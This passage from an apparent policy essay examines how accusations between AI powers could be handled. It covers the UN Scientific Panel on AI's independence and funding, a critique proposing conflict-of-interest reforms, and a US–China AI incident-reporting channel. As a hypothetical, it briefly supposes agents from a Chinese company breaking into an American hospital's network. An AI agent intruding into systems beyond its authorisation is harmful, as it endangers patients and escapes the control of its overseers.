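An international body might look more neutral, but its independence can also be questioned. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026, has 40 members from different disciplines and regions who serve in a personal capacity. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) doubt that the panel has shown its independence from either governments or industry. Member states appoint the experts. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund pay for the work, but the panel has not disclosed how much each gives or on what conditions, nor has it published its members' financial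 interests. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

Two of Tucker and colleagues' criticisms are particularly relevant to accusations. First, the panel relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Second, it presents a broad consensus, adding only that no member endorses every point, while Tucker and colleagues would like it to set out the disagreements. They propose published declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding and a clear separation from the UN office that runs the panel's secretariat.

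These reforms would make the panel more credible when it summarises research, but it still could not investigate accusations, because it has no right to enter a company or see its records. It could help by publishing standards for investigators, such as what counts as good evidence of distillation, before anyone had to apply them to a named company. Governments would find it easier to agree then, because none would yet know whether a standard would help or hurt it.

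The newest tool for handling accusations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The American statement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

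A private channel lets a government ask before it accuses. If agents from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network, American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts whether they knew about it, and the Chinese side could privately admit an accident. This would work best for incidents that neither government wanted. It would work badly for distillation, which American agencies think the Chinese government already knows about, and worse for a covert state programme, which a government can deny.

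The channel as announced carries messages but includes no team to check them. It also works only if the other side answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, but China declined the call. The two governments could make the channel more useful by agreeing in advance on a few technical experts acceptable to both, and on the logs each side would preserve for them after an incident. They would have to choose the experts before an incident because afterward each side would suspect the other's candidates of having already reached a conclusion.
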